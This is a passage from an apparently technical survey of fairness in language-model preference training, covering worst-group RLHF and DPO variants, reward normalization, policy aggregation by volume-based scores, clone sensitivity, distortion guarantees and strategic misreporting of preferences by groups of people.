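In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026), Hoang, Zhao and colleagues tested three gradient methods on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same material in eight languages, treating each language as a task. Storing a full gradient for every language would take too much memory, so they applied the methods separately to blocks of parameters. This weakens the guarantee, because training can stop even when a coordinated change across blocks would help every language.

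All three methods raised average scores on the eight languages by 0.8 to 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning with balanced data. Part of that gain came from reducing the damage that fine-tuning does. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 71.2 on five other languages before fine-tuning, 68.1 after balanced fine-tuning and 70.8 with multiple-gradient descent. Hoang and colleagues didn't compare their methods with a sweep of language weights, so the results don't show that gradient methods beat a well-tuned weighted sum.

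In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train language models on people's choices between answers, where aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. They object that multiple-gradient descent may stop at an arbitrary point that ignores the trade-off a user asked for. Their method starts from the gradient weighted by the user's weights, then searches nearby for the step that makes the smallest gain across objectives as large as possible. An objective's share of this correction can't exceed the weight the user gave it.

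Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than rival methods on summarization and safety tasks. They also prove that any point their training converges to is stationary for the user's weighted sum, so the user's weights still specify the trade-off. Ordinary training on that sum is also meant to reach a stationary point, so the advantage must come from which of these points training approaches, or how quickly.

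### A trade-off nobody stated

A method that stops at a Pareto-optimal model still makes a trade-off between groups, even if nobody set any weights. The trade-off can depend on where training starts. In the earlier group DRO example, the correct prediction is 0 for group A and 2 for group B, and the loss is squared error. Any prediction between 0 and 2 is Pareto-optimal, because moving it helps one group and harms the other.

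Multiple-gradient descent therefore never leaves a starting point in that range. If it starts at 0.2, the result of average training in that example, it stays there, even though B's loss is far higher than A's. If it starts below 0, it moves to 0, which is ideal for A, and if it starts above 2, it moves to 2, which is ideal for B. The method found balanced models in the experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee balance. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so a rule that allows only steps that help every group can preserve any imbalance that model already has.

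The units of the losses matter too, as the rescaled row in the first table shows. Chen and Liu (2026), in *SIMS*, point out that multiplying a loss by a positive constant leaves the set of Pareto-optimal models unchanged but can change which of them training favors. They propose an objective that doesn't depend on the scale of the losses. Software can also rescale gradients without the user noticing. According to Kurin and colleagues, Sener and Koltun's code divides each gradient by both its length and the task's current loss. Removing the effect of units keeps them from accidentally favoring a group, but it doesn't establish how much each group should count.

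Even the ranking of the methods depends on the weights. In the translation tests by Xin and colleagues, multiple-gradient descent did better than PCGrad when French counted for 90 percent of the score, but worse when the languages counted equally.

Multiple-gradient descent's rule for taking a step resembles Sen's intersection rule over the full set of weightings, because a step that lowers every group's loss lowers the weighted sum under every weighting. When the ranking of options depends on the weighting, Sen's rule leaves them unranked, while multiple-gradient descent keeps the current model.

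Narrowing the set of admissible weights reduces the influence of the starting point. If everyone agrees that group B should get between 30 and 70 percent of the weight, a developer can run the same algorithm on the two weighted sums at those limits instead of on the group losses. The algorithm would then stop at 0.6 if it started from 0.2, and at 1.4 if it started from 1.9.

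## Preference training for the worst-off group of people

Most of the methods so far measure a model's loss against known answers, such as the next word in a document. There is no known answer to how a chatbot should word a condolence or discuss a divisive election. Developers instead show people pairs of replies, ask which they prefer, and train on the choices. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps:

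1. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on good examples. The result is the reference model.
2. People compare pairs of replies, and the developer fits a reward function, called the reward model, to their choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. This penalty limits how far the model can drift from its starting point.

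Step 2 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two replies. Equal rewards give 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent.

### What a single reward model averages

Suppose 80 percent of the comparisons come from group A, whose members choose reply 1 with probability 0.9, and 20 percent from group B, whose members choose it with probability 0.2. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to the pooled data reproduces the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by their shares of the data. Here the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The model therefore predicts that a member of B will choose reply 1, although four in five choose reply 2.

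Pooled preference training averages how often people choose a reply, which can differ from how much they value it. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer reply 1 by 3 units of reward and the other 40 percent prefer reply 2 by 6. Reply 2 has the higher average reward, by 0.6. But the first group picks reply 1 about 95 percent of the time and the second group almost never does, so reply 1 wins 57 percent of comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that pooled training follows the Borda count, which scores a reply by how often it beats the alternatives. It also shows that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

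Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how badly one reward function must fit each group. For two groups, the distance between the pooled parameters and a group's own is at least

ε(1 − η)/(4D),

where η is the group's share of the data, ε is the difference between the two groups' choice probabilities, and D limits the size of the features that the reward function uses. In the first example ε is 0.7, so the bound is 0.14/D for the minority and 0.035/D for the majority.

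A related bound on the final policy shows only that a policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of at least one group's ideal. This has been called an impossibility result, but when groups want different replies, any policy they share has the same shortfall, including one trained for the worst-off group.

### Separate rewards and a max-min policy

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group. If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, the algorithm sorts people by their choices. It starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each person to the model that best predicts that person's choices. It then refits each model to its own people, and repeats until the assignments settle. The policy π is trained to maximize

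min over u of E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where rᵤ(x, y) is group u's reward for reply y to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and takes a training step for that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found the same kind of jump unstable in group DRO.

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. The simulated annotators preferred the more positive review in 80 percent of the comparisons and the shorter one in 20 percent. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority who preferred short ones, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. The two aims hardly conflict, though, since a short review can be as positive as a long one.

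The second test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated annotators from pairs of groups with different tastes. The clustering put all the simulated users in the right groups after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on increasingly lopsided data. The table shows the percentage of each group's choices that these models predicted correctly.

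| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8 | 48.8 |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4 | 45.2 |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6 | 42.0 |

A two-to-one majority is enough to push accuracy on the minority below chance. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging underserves minorities, again in a controlled setting rather than on production data.

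Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 judge the policies' replies to 50 prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives win rates in percent for the first and second group in each pair. In the lopsided data, the second group is the minority.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward, 1 to 1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
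| One reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

For the second group, max-min training beats the models trained on a 10-to-1 split by 10 to 15 points. But the max-min models were apparently trained on evenly split users, so the single reward trained on an even split is a fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, the second group gains 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points in the three pairs. These gains could easily be chance, because a win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. In two of the three pairs, most of the second group's improvement over the 10-to-1 model came from balancing the data.

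Max-min training also works poorly when the worst-off group is small, because that group's reward model is trained only on its own few comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test and found that the minority had to supply about 20 percent of the data before its results came close to the majority's. Their reward models share a layer trained on everyone's comparisons, and only a small part of each model is specific to one group. This raised win rates by up to 20 percent over MaxMin-RLHF, but it depends on the groups having some tastes in common.

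Real annotators may also be harder to sort into groups than simulated ones with fixed tastes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that when groups are hidden, choices between two replies may not contain enough information to tell the groups apart. Chidambaram and colleagues recommend richer feedback, such as comparisons among three replies.

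### Worst-group weighting without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model, making the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely than they were under the reference model. If h is the resulting change in the log of the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected one's, the loss is log(1 + e^(−βh)). Ramesh and colleagues apply this loss to each group separately and minimize the highest group loss, updating the group weights exponentially as group DRO does. Their method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has the same initials.

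In Ramesh and colleagues' setup, the prompt includes the user's group, which removes most of the conflict between groups. They prove that if the policy can be any function of the prompt, the best policy for the worst-off group is also the best on average, because the model can give each group its own ideal replies. Robust training can then help only where the model or the data is limited. Singh and colleagues found much the same for classifiers that are given each person's group.

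The main test used Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. A country's most common answer counted as the preferred one, and a random other answer as the rejected one. Over five runs, a version of the method with a squared loss lowered the highest group loss and raised the lowest group accuracy. This version gave extra weight to the two groups that the model had handled worst before preference training. If Ramesh and colleagues number the countries in the order they list them, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data, so a method that favored small groups wouldn't have given it extra weight. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

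In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) also let the policy depend on the user's groups, which may overlap, but they aim for more than a low worst-group loss. They compare each group's average welfare with what the best fixed mix of replies would give that group. The ratio between the two is called distortion, and a distortion of 1 means the policy matches the fixed mix. On people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person, their method had an average worst-group distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same mix.

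### Inconsistent or badly served?

A group's preference loss may be high only because its choices are inconsistent. If a group splits evenly on every comparison, its loss stays high whatever the model does, like that of the coin-toss client in the federated learning example. Worst-group training can then neglect another group whose choices are predictable.

An even split may come from careless answers or from members who firmly disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how well pairwise choices can distinguish these two causes. Ramesh and colleagues' survey test avoids the problem only because it always treats a country's most common answer as the preferred one. The data therefore look consistent even when a question divides a country almost in half, and they don't reflect the views of the country's own minority.

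Fitting separate reward models doesn't solve this. The Bradley–Terry model treats inconsistent choices as small differences in reward, so a 60–40 split gives a reward gap of 0.41 and a 95–5 split gives 2.94. Mukherjee and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy spreads probability most widely over replies. Max-min training may therefore prioritize a group that has little to gain.

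### The added constant

People compare replies to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts their choice using only the difference between the two replies' rewards. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards for a prompt therefore leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The constant can differ for each prompt and group, and no number of comparisons will reveal it.

Suppose group A gets a reward of 3 from the first policy and 2 from the second, while group B gets 1 and 1.5. The lower reward is 1 under the first policy and 1.5 under the second, so max-min picks the second. Adding 3 to both of B's rewards makes them 4 and 4.5. B still prefers the second policy by 0.5, but the lower reward is now 3 under the first policy and 2 under the second, so max-min picks the first.

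Adding a constant to the rewards can change which policy Nash welfare favors, because Nash welfare multiplies the rewards. The two policies' products tie at 3 with the original rewards, but are 12 and 9 after adding the constant. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because the constant adds the same amount to every policy's total. Zhong and colleagues fix one constant, large enough to keep every reward positive, and acknowledge that a different constant can lead to a different policy.

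Other researchers normalize the rewards. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains that max-min training needs this because a group whose rewards are lower than everyone else's for every reply would otherwise largely determine the policy. The table shows the example under several normalizations, assuming that each policy always gives one of two replies, that the reference model gives each half the time, and that β = 1. Adding 3 to B's rewards doesn't change any of the normalized rows.

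| Normalization | A's scores | B's scores | Lowest, first policy | Lowest, second policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2 | 1, 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Second |
| None, 3 added to B | 3, 2 | 4, 4.5 | 3 | 2 | First |
| Subtract the lowest reward | 1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Subtract the mean | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | First |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1 | −1 | Tie |
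| Subtract the highest reward | 0, −1 | −0.5, 0 | −0.5 | −1 | First |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.38, −0.62 | −0.28, 0.22 | −0.28 | −0.62 | First |

Subtracting the lowest reward makes the result depend on replies that nobody would want. If B gives a third reply a reward of −10, B's scores rise to 11 and 11.5, and B no longer affects the choice. For a language model, the reply with the lowest reward is probably gibberish.

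Subtracting each group's mean reward under the reference model measures improvement over that model, but does not account for how badly the model served the group to begin with. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales every group's preferences to the same spread, so a mild preference can count as much as an urgent need. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that a similar step in common training algorithms can favor majority preferences or ones that are easier to learn.

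Subtracting the highest reward each group could get from that group's reward turns max-min into minimax regret. Wang and colleagues' normalization does nearly the same thing. It subtracts β log E[e^(r/β)], where the average is over the reference model's replies. This is the highest reward, after the penalty, that any policy could earn from the group. Regret seems the most defensible choice because it measures what each group gives up by sharing a model. But it gives low priority to a group whose best available reply is still poor, and to one whose careless preference judgments make its reward gaps look small.

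*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another option, anchoring the scale with an "I don't know" reply, and notes that the penalties then need careful calibration. Using that anchor across groups would require assuming that they all value the reply equally. Every normalization requires some such assumption about when two groups are equally well off, and comparisons within each group can't test it.

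Ramesh and colleagues avoid the constant because the DPO loss uses only differences between rewards. However, their objective measures how well a model predicts people's choices rather than how well off those people are. The next section covers some newer methods that need no common scale.

### Mixing models that already exist

Training a policy with reinforcement learning on several reward models is expensive. Wang and colleagues instead start with one finished model per set of preferences and multiply their probabilities:

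π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^λ₁ × π₂(y | x)^λ₂ × … × πₖ(y | x)^λₖ.

They prove that, for the right weighting λ, this is the policy max-min training would reach with their normalized rewards. Finding λ requires only samples from the reference model and the probabilities the finished models give them. In the two-group example, A's model gives the first reply with probability 0.73 and B's model gives it with probability 0.38. The method puts a weight of 0.49 on A's model, and the mixture gives the first reply with probability 0.56. Each group then falls 0.068 short of its best penalized reward.

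Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5-7B, using three qualities (helpfulness, harmlessness and humor) in place of groups of people. The table shows the lowest of the three win rates against the reference model, in percent.

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with learned weights | 46.3 | 53.1 |
| Equal average of the models' parameters | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |

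With the weaker penalty, every method left the model worse than the reference on at least one quality. The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF also uses different reward data and normalization, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. The mixture needs less training but more memory, because all the models have to run together.

### Whose feedback to collect

A developer can also help badly served people earlier, by asking them more questions. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, assume that an AI model guesses everyone's preferences and that the developer can afford true answers for only some comparisons. Each person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. The method repeatedly buys the answer that adds most to total welfare, which is approximately proportional to

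s × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1),

where s is the estimated error that the answer would remove, w is the person's weight, U is their current utility, and ρ sets the priority for people with low utility. Three other language models supply the estimates of s. At ρ = 1, current utility makes no difference. At ρ = −5, removing the same error counts about twice as much for somebody with a utility of 0.75 as for somebody with 0.90.

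Ding and colleagues tested this on simulated people with synthetic preferences. They gave double weight to a random tenth of the people and set ρ to −5. With true answers for 20 percent of comparisons, the trained model achieved 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement that true answers for all comparisons would bring. The best rival selection method achieved 50 to 59 percent.

The priorities strongly affected the training labels. With ρ = 1, doubling the chosen tenth's weight raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points and used more than a third of the budget on it. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced the gain but left more answers for poorly represented people outside the group. After training, the priorities made almost no difference, and finding the AI's mistakes accurately mattered more than choosing whose mistakes to fix first. On the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four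 settings of the priorities, no measure of utility varied by more than 0.13 points.

In a small test with 13 human raters, the method's replies had an average rank of 2.30 out of 4, almost the same as the 2.31 for a model trained on all the true answers. That model's replies came first more often, in 38 percent of cases compared with 27 percent for the method's. These results also depend on people answering honestly, and a rule that directs more attention to badly served people may give them a reason to exaggerate.

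### Use outside research

No laboratory appears to have reported training a released model with a worst-group preference objective. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers had not yet applied methods from social choice or pluralistic alignment to broadly available models. Experiments remain small. For example, *APPA* (2026), which combines fair preference training with federated learning, used models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

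Public input has gone further in choosing the written principles that guide a model's training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public deliberate over these principles. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well on standard benchmarks. Because people settle their disagreements when they choose the principles, this method doesn't need a reward for each group or a common scale.

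## Combining policies when reward scales cannot be compared

Every normalization in the last section assumed something about when two groups are equally well off. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, try to avoid such assumptions by replacing a person's reward for a policy with the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better than that one. Multiplying someone's rewards by ten, or adding three to all of them, doesn't change how they rank policies, so it doesn't change this share.

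### Scoring a policy by what it beats

Alamdari and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. These are the same for everyone, but each person i has their own reward Rᵢ(s, a) for action a in state s.

A policy determines how often, in the long run, the system is in state s and takes action a. If d(s, a) is that frequency, person i's average reward is the sum of d(s, a) × Rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions. The frequencies that policies can produce form a solid shape with flat sides, the occupancy polytope. There are infinitely many policies, but volume still gives a way to say what share of them a person ranks below a given one. If a policy gives person i an average reward of v, its score for that person is

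Fᵢ(v) = (volume of the part where person i gets at most v) / (total volume).

Suppose a speaker in a shared office can play jazz or rock, and three of the five workers like jazz while two like rock. There is one state and two actions, so a policy is the share of time p that the speaker plays jazz, and the polytope is the line segment from 0 to 1. A jazz fan prefers p to every policy with less jazz, so the policy's score is p for a jazz fan and 1 − p for a rock fan.

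Now suppose the jazz fans' reward functions give 1 for jazz and 0 for rock, and the rock fans' give 10 for rock and 0 for jazz. The sum of rewards is 3p + 20(1 − p), so maximizing it means playing only rock. If you divide the rock fans' rewards by 10, maximizing the sum means playing only jazz. Maximizing the lowest original reward gives 91 percent jazz, because 9 percent rock gives a rock fan about as much reward as 91 percent jazz gives a jazz fan. The scores p and 1 − p are the same on either scale.

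### Four ways to combine the scores

A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone's score is at least q. Alamdari and colleagues search for the policy with the highest q. In the office, that policy is half jazz and half rock. They prove that some policy always has a q of at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses Branko Grünbaum's theorem that any flat cut through a convex shape's center of mass leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policy at the center of mass therefore gives everyone a score of at least 1/e. Finding that policy doesn't take anyone's preferences into account, so the search can often do much better.

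The 1/e bound can't be raised. If three people each object to a different one of three actions, no policy gives all of them a score above 4/9, and this limit falls toward 1/e as the numbers of people and actions grow. In the paper's own example, each person instead wants a different action, and three such people can all reach 5/9.

The proportional veto core lets any set of people veto a share of policies, measured by volume, equal to their share of the population. If 60 percent of people all prefer the same set of policies to the proposed one, and that set makes up slightly more than 40 percent of the volume, they can block the proposal. In the office, the jazz fans can block anything below 60 percent jazz and the rock fans can block anything above it, so the speaker plays 60 percent jazz. Some policy always survives, allowing for a small tolerance. To find one, each of the n people in turn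 deletes the policies they like least, up to 1/n of the original volume. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) notes that the core has been used to choose wind farm sites and manage spent nuclear fuel, and studies a family of rules that give up some of its protection for minorities to give majorities more power.

Under approval voting, a person approves every policy with a score of at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The Borda count picks the policy with the highest total score. Both rules always have a winner, but finding it can be hard. Under approval voting, some policy has everyone's approval when α is at most 1/e, but finding the winner is NP-hard when α is above 7/8, which means no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding the Borda winner is hard too. They use optimization software that works well on moderate problems,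 and prove that a q-quantile fair policy gets at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda total.

The scores remove the units but do not determine how much each group should count. If 99 of 100 workers liked jazz, it would still play only half the time under quantile fairness, 99 percent of the time under the veto core, and all the time under the Borda count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options and three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner. Choosing a rule is therefore another way of choosing how to trade one group's interests against another's.

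### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested most of these rules in a simulation where an inspector can check only one of five warehouses at a time. Unchecked warehouses can become risky and then have an incident, and each person cares about incidents at particular warehouses. The simulation has 243 states and six actions. They multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, so people's reward scales didn't match.

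The table shows the Gini index and Nash welfare of the results, after rescaling each person's reward to run from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best. A lower Gini index means a more equal outcome. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the rewards, so higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
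| Sum of raw rewards | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Lowest raw reward | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Quantile fairness gave the most equal results. With ten people, its Nash welfare was lower than the Borda count's, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

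The experiment is better evidence that mismatched scales do harm than that volumes are the right remedy, because the first two rules used the mismatched rewards. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) proposed a simpler remedy, which is to rescale each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1 and then add them up. This method also ignores the original units, but the experiment didn't include it.

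Estimating the scores from 500,000 random policies took up to two hours, and each rule then took less than ten minutes to run. Alamdari and colleagues say that problems with more than thousands of people, states and actions will require better algorithms, and a language model has vastly more possible replies than that.

### Is volume a fair yardstick?

A policy's score depends on what else the system could do and on how the developer describes the options. Suppose the office speaker gets a second rock playlist identical to the first, or can also play static, which each worker likes as little as the music they don't care for. The table shows the percentage of jazz under each rule. For approval voting and the veto core, a range means the rule allows any value within it.

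| Options | Quantile fairness | Veto core | Approval, α = 0.8 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz, rock | 50 | 60 | 80–100 | 100 |
| Jazz, two identical rock playlists | 29 | 37 | 55–100 | 100 |
| Jazz, rock, static | 50 | 37–77 | 55–100 | 60 |

Duplicating the rock playlist gives three actions, so the polytope becomes a triangle, and the share of policies that play jazz more than a fraction p of the time falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)². A jazz fan's score is then 1 − (1 − p)² and a rock fan's is (1 − p)². The two are equal at p ≈ 0.29, so quantile fairness cuts jazz from 50 to 29 percent of the time, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

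Adding static, which nobody wants, has a similar effect on the Borda count. If the speaker never plays static, the total score is 3[1 − (1 − p)²] + 2[1 − p²], which is highest at p = 0.6, so jazz falls from 100 to 60 percent. The veto core widens, and the policy its algorithm picks now depends on who deletes first. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, criticizes the ordinary Borda count for the same sensitivity to near-copies and to options that are worse for everybody.

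Measuring the policies differently can fix the problem with duplicates. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, a 2014 interview, the philosopher discusses using the Borda count to choose between actions when you are unsure which moral theory is right. He gives each option a size, and splitting an option splits its size too, so the scores of the other options stay the same. Ordinary volume doesn't work like this, because a duplicate action adds a dimension. In the office, you could instead draw the share of jazz uniformly between 0 and 1, then divide the remaining time between the two rock playlists. That restores the original results, but only if the developer recognizes that the playlists are the same.

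Even with a fixed set of actions, there is more than one way to measure volume. For example, suppose a robot leaves home with probability a each hour it is there, and always returns an hour later. It is away a third of the time when a is 1/2, and half the time, the maximum, when a is 1. Someone who wants the robot away gives the policy with a = 1/2 a score of 2/3 if volume is measured over the fraction of time away, but 1/2 if it is measured over a.

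A high score may also be weak evidence that a policy is good. Suppose 100 people each want to hear a different one of 100 songs. If the speaker plays all the songs equally often, each person hears their favorite only 1 percent of the time, yet prefers this policy to 63 percent of all possible policies. The problem would be worse for a language model, because most possible policies produce gibberish, so nearly any sensible policy would beat almost all the others.

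Some dependence on other options is unavoidable, though. Conitzer and colleagues explain Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which covers methods that combine any set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent ranking. With three or more options, any such method that respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair must always follow a single person's preferences. Dhillon and Mertens similarly argue that, without a common scale, evidence that one person prefers A to B more strongly than another does must come from how A and B compare with other options.

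Their own method has the same weakness. If jazz fans hate static and give it −9, rescaling puts jazz at 1 and rock at 0.9 for them. Three jazz fans then lose only 0.3 in total from a switch to rock, while two rock fans gain 2, so the speaker switches from playing only jazz to playing only rock. Regret also depends on which other policies are available. A developer can choose the comparison set deliberately and include only policies that somebody might seriously propose.

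### Axioms that preference training can break

Ordinary preference training has similar problems. Halpern and colleagues explain that it is sensitive to near-copies because it follows the Borda count, at least when the reward model can give every reply its own reward. Suppose 55 percent of people prefer reply A to reply B, so A gets the higher reward. If we then add C, a clumsier version of B that everybody ranks just below B, A wins 55 percent of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 45 percent against A and 100 percent against C, an average of 72.5 percent, so B now gets the highest reward.

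Language models often produce several wordings of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes giving less weight to replies with many close neighbors, and proves that near-copies then have little effect on the rewards. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

Preference training can even overrule a unanimous preference. Real reward models can't set each reply's reward separately, because the same parameters determine all of them. As an extreme case, suppose the reward is just a multiple of a reply's length, and everyone prefers a 10-word reply to an 11-word one and a 20-word reply to both. The two comparisons with the 20-word reply involve much larger differences in length, so training makes the multiple positive, which ranks the 11-word reply above the 10-word one. Halpern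 and colleagues describe a proof that such failures can occur for a broad class of training losses when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The proof doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

A single reward function also can't represent a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy whose replies win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. In a cycle, this policy gives each of the three replies some of the time. Adding a near-copy of a reply can change the policy, although adding an exact copy doesn't.

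### A guarantee for every group

Comparisons can hide how much people care, so any method that relies on them can have a distortion above 1, meaning it produces less welfare than the best fixed mix of replies. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with utility differences multiplied by β, so a higher β means more reliable choices. Halpern and colleagues report that when β is large, pooled reward training without a penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about β. For Nash learning, the worst case is about β/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison.

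Brodkey and colleagues extend the Nash learning guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

The factor is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 4. No method can guarantee a lower factor if group membership gives no information about what people want.

Collecting one comparison per person can fail to reveal which reply has the highest average utility. Suppose β = 4, and 17 percent of people value one reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 83 percent value that reply at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first reply has an average utility of 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of any other. But when it is compared with another reply, the minority chooses it 98 percent of the time and the majority 40 percent, so overall it wins half its comparisons. Every other pair is also a tie, so the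 comparisons don't distinguish the first reply from the rest.

The bound is much better for groups whose members agree. If everyone in a group shares a favorite reply, and the policy is free to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. The algorithm keeps a separate mix of replies for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for their groups. After each comparison, it updates only the mixes for that user's groups. Adding groups requires little extra data, but small groups still need enough members for the algorithm to learn from.

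Worst-group training gives a weaker guarantee, because a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from its own best result. In the coffee experiment described earlier, the average worst-group distortion was 1.08 for the group-based method, 1.12 for serving a random coffee, and 1.28 for Nash learning for the whole population. Random choice did much worse on simulated ratings of six answers to a question, two of which were wrong, with a distortion of 1.74 compared with 1.07 for the group-based method.

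Each group's benchmark is its own best fixed mix, so the guarantee doesn't require comparing welfare across groups. But a group's welfare is the average of its members' utilities, so utilities must still be comparable within each group. Brodkey and colleagues deal with this by assuming that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β.

The method also avoids much of the conflict by giving different people different replies. If two groups must share one policy and each values only its own favorite reply, at least one group gets at most half of its best result, which is a distortion of at least 2. With 100 such groups, at least one has a distortion of 100 or more. This is true even of the policy that mixes the favorite replies equally, which each group prefers to 63 percent of all policies.

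## Misreporting preferences to a robust objective

The voting rules in the last section and the training methods before them treat people's reported preferences as their true ones. But people who know how a developer combines their preferences may get a better result by exaggerating. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports.

Few rules meet this standard. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner without using chance. If people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the same person's favorite. Researchers have looked for ways around the theorem by limiting the preferences people can have, letting rules use chance, or charging people for their influence.

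### Three groups on a line

Suppose a developer has to set how cautious a model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and three groups have ideal settings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Each group's loss is the distance between the setting and that group's ideal. Minimizing the worst-group loss gives a setting of 0.55, halfway between the lowest and highest ideals. If the first group falsely reports an ideal of 0, the setting moves to 0.45. The first group's true loss falls from 0.35 to 0.25, and the third group's rises from 0.35 to 0.45.

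| Rule | Honest reports | Group 1 reports 0 | Change in group 1's true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the extremes | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.40 | −0.067 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

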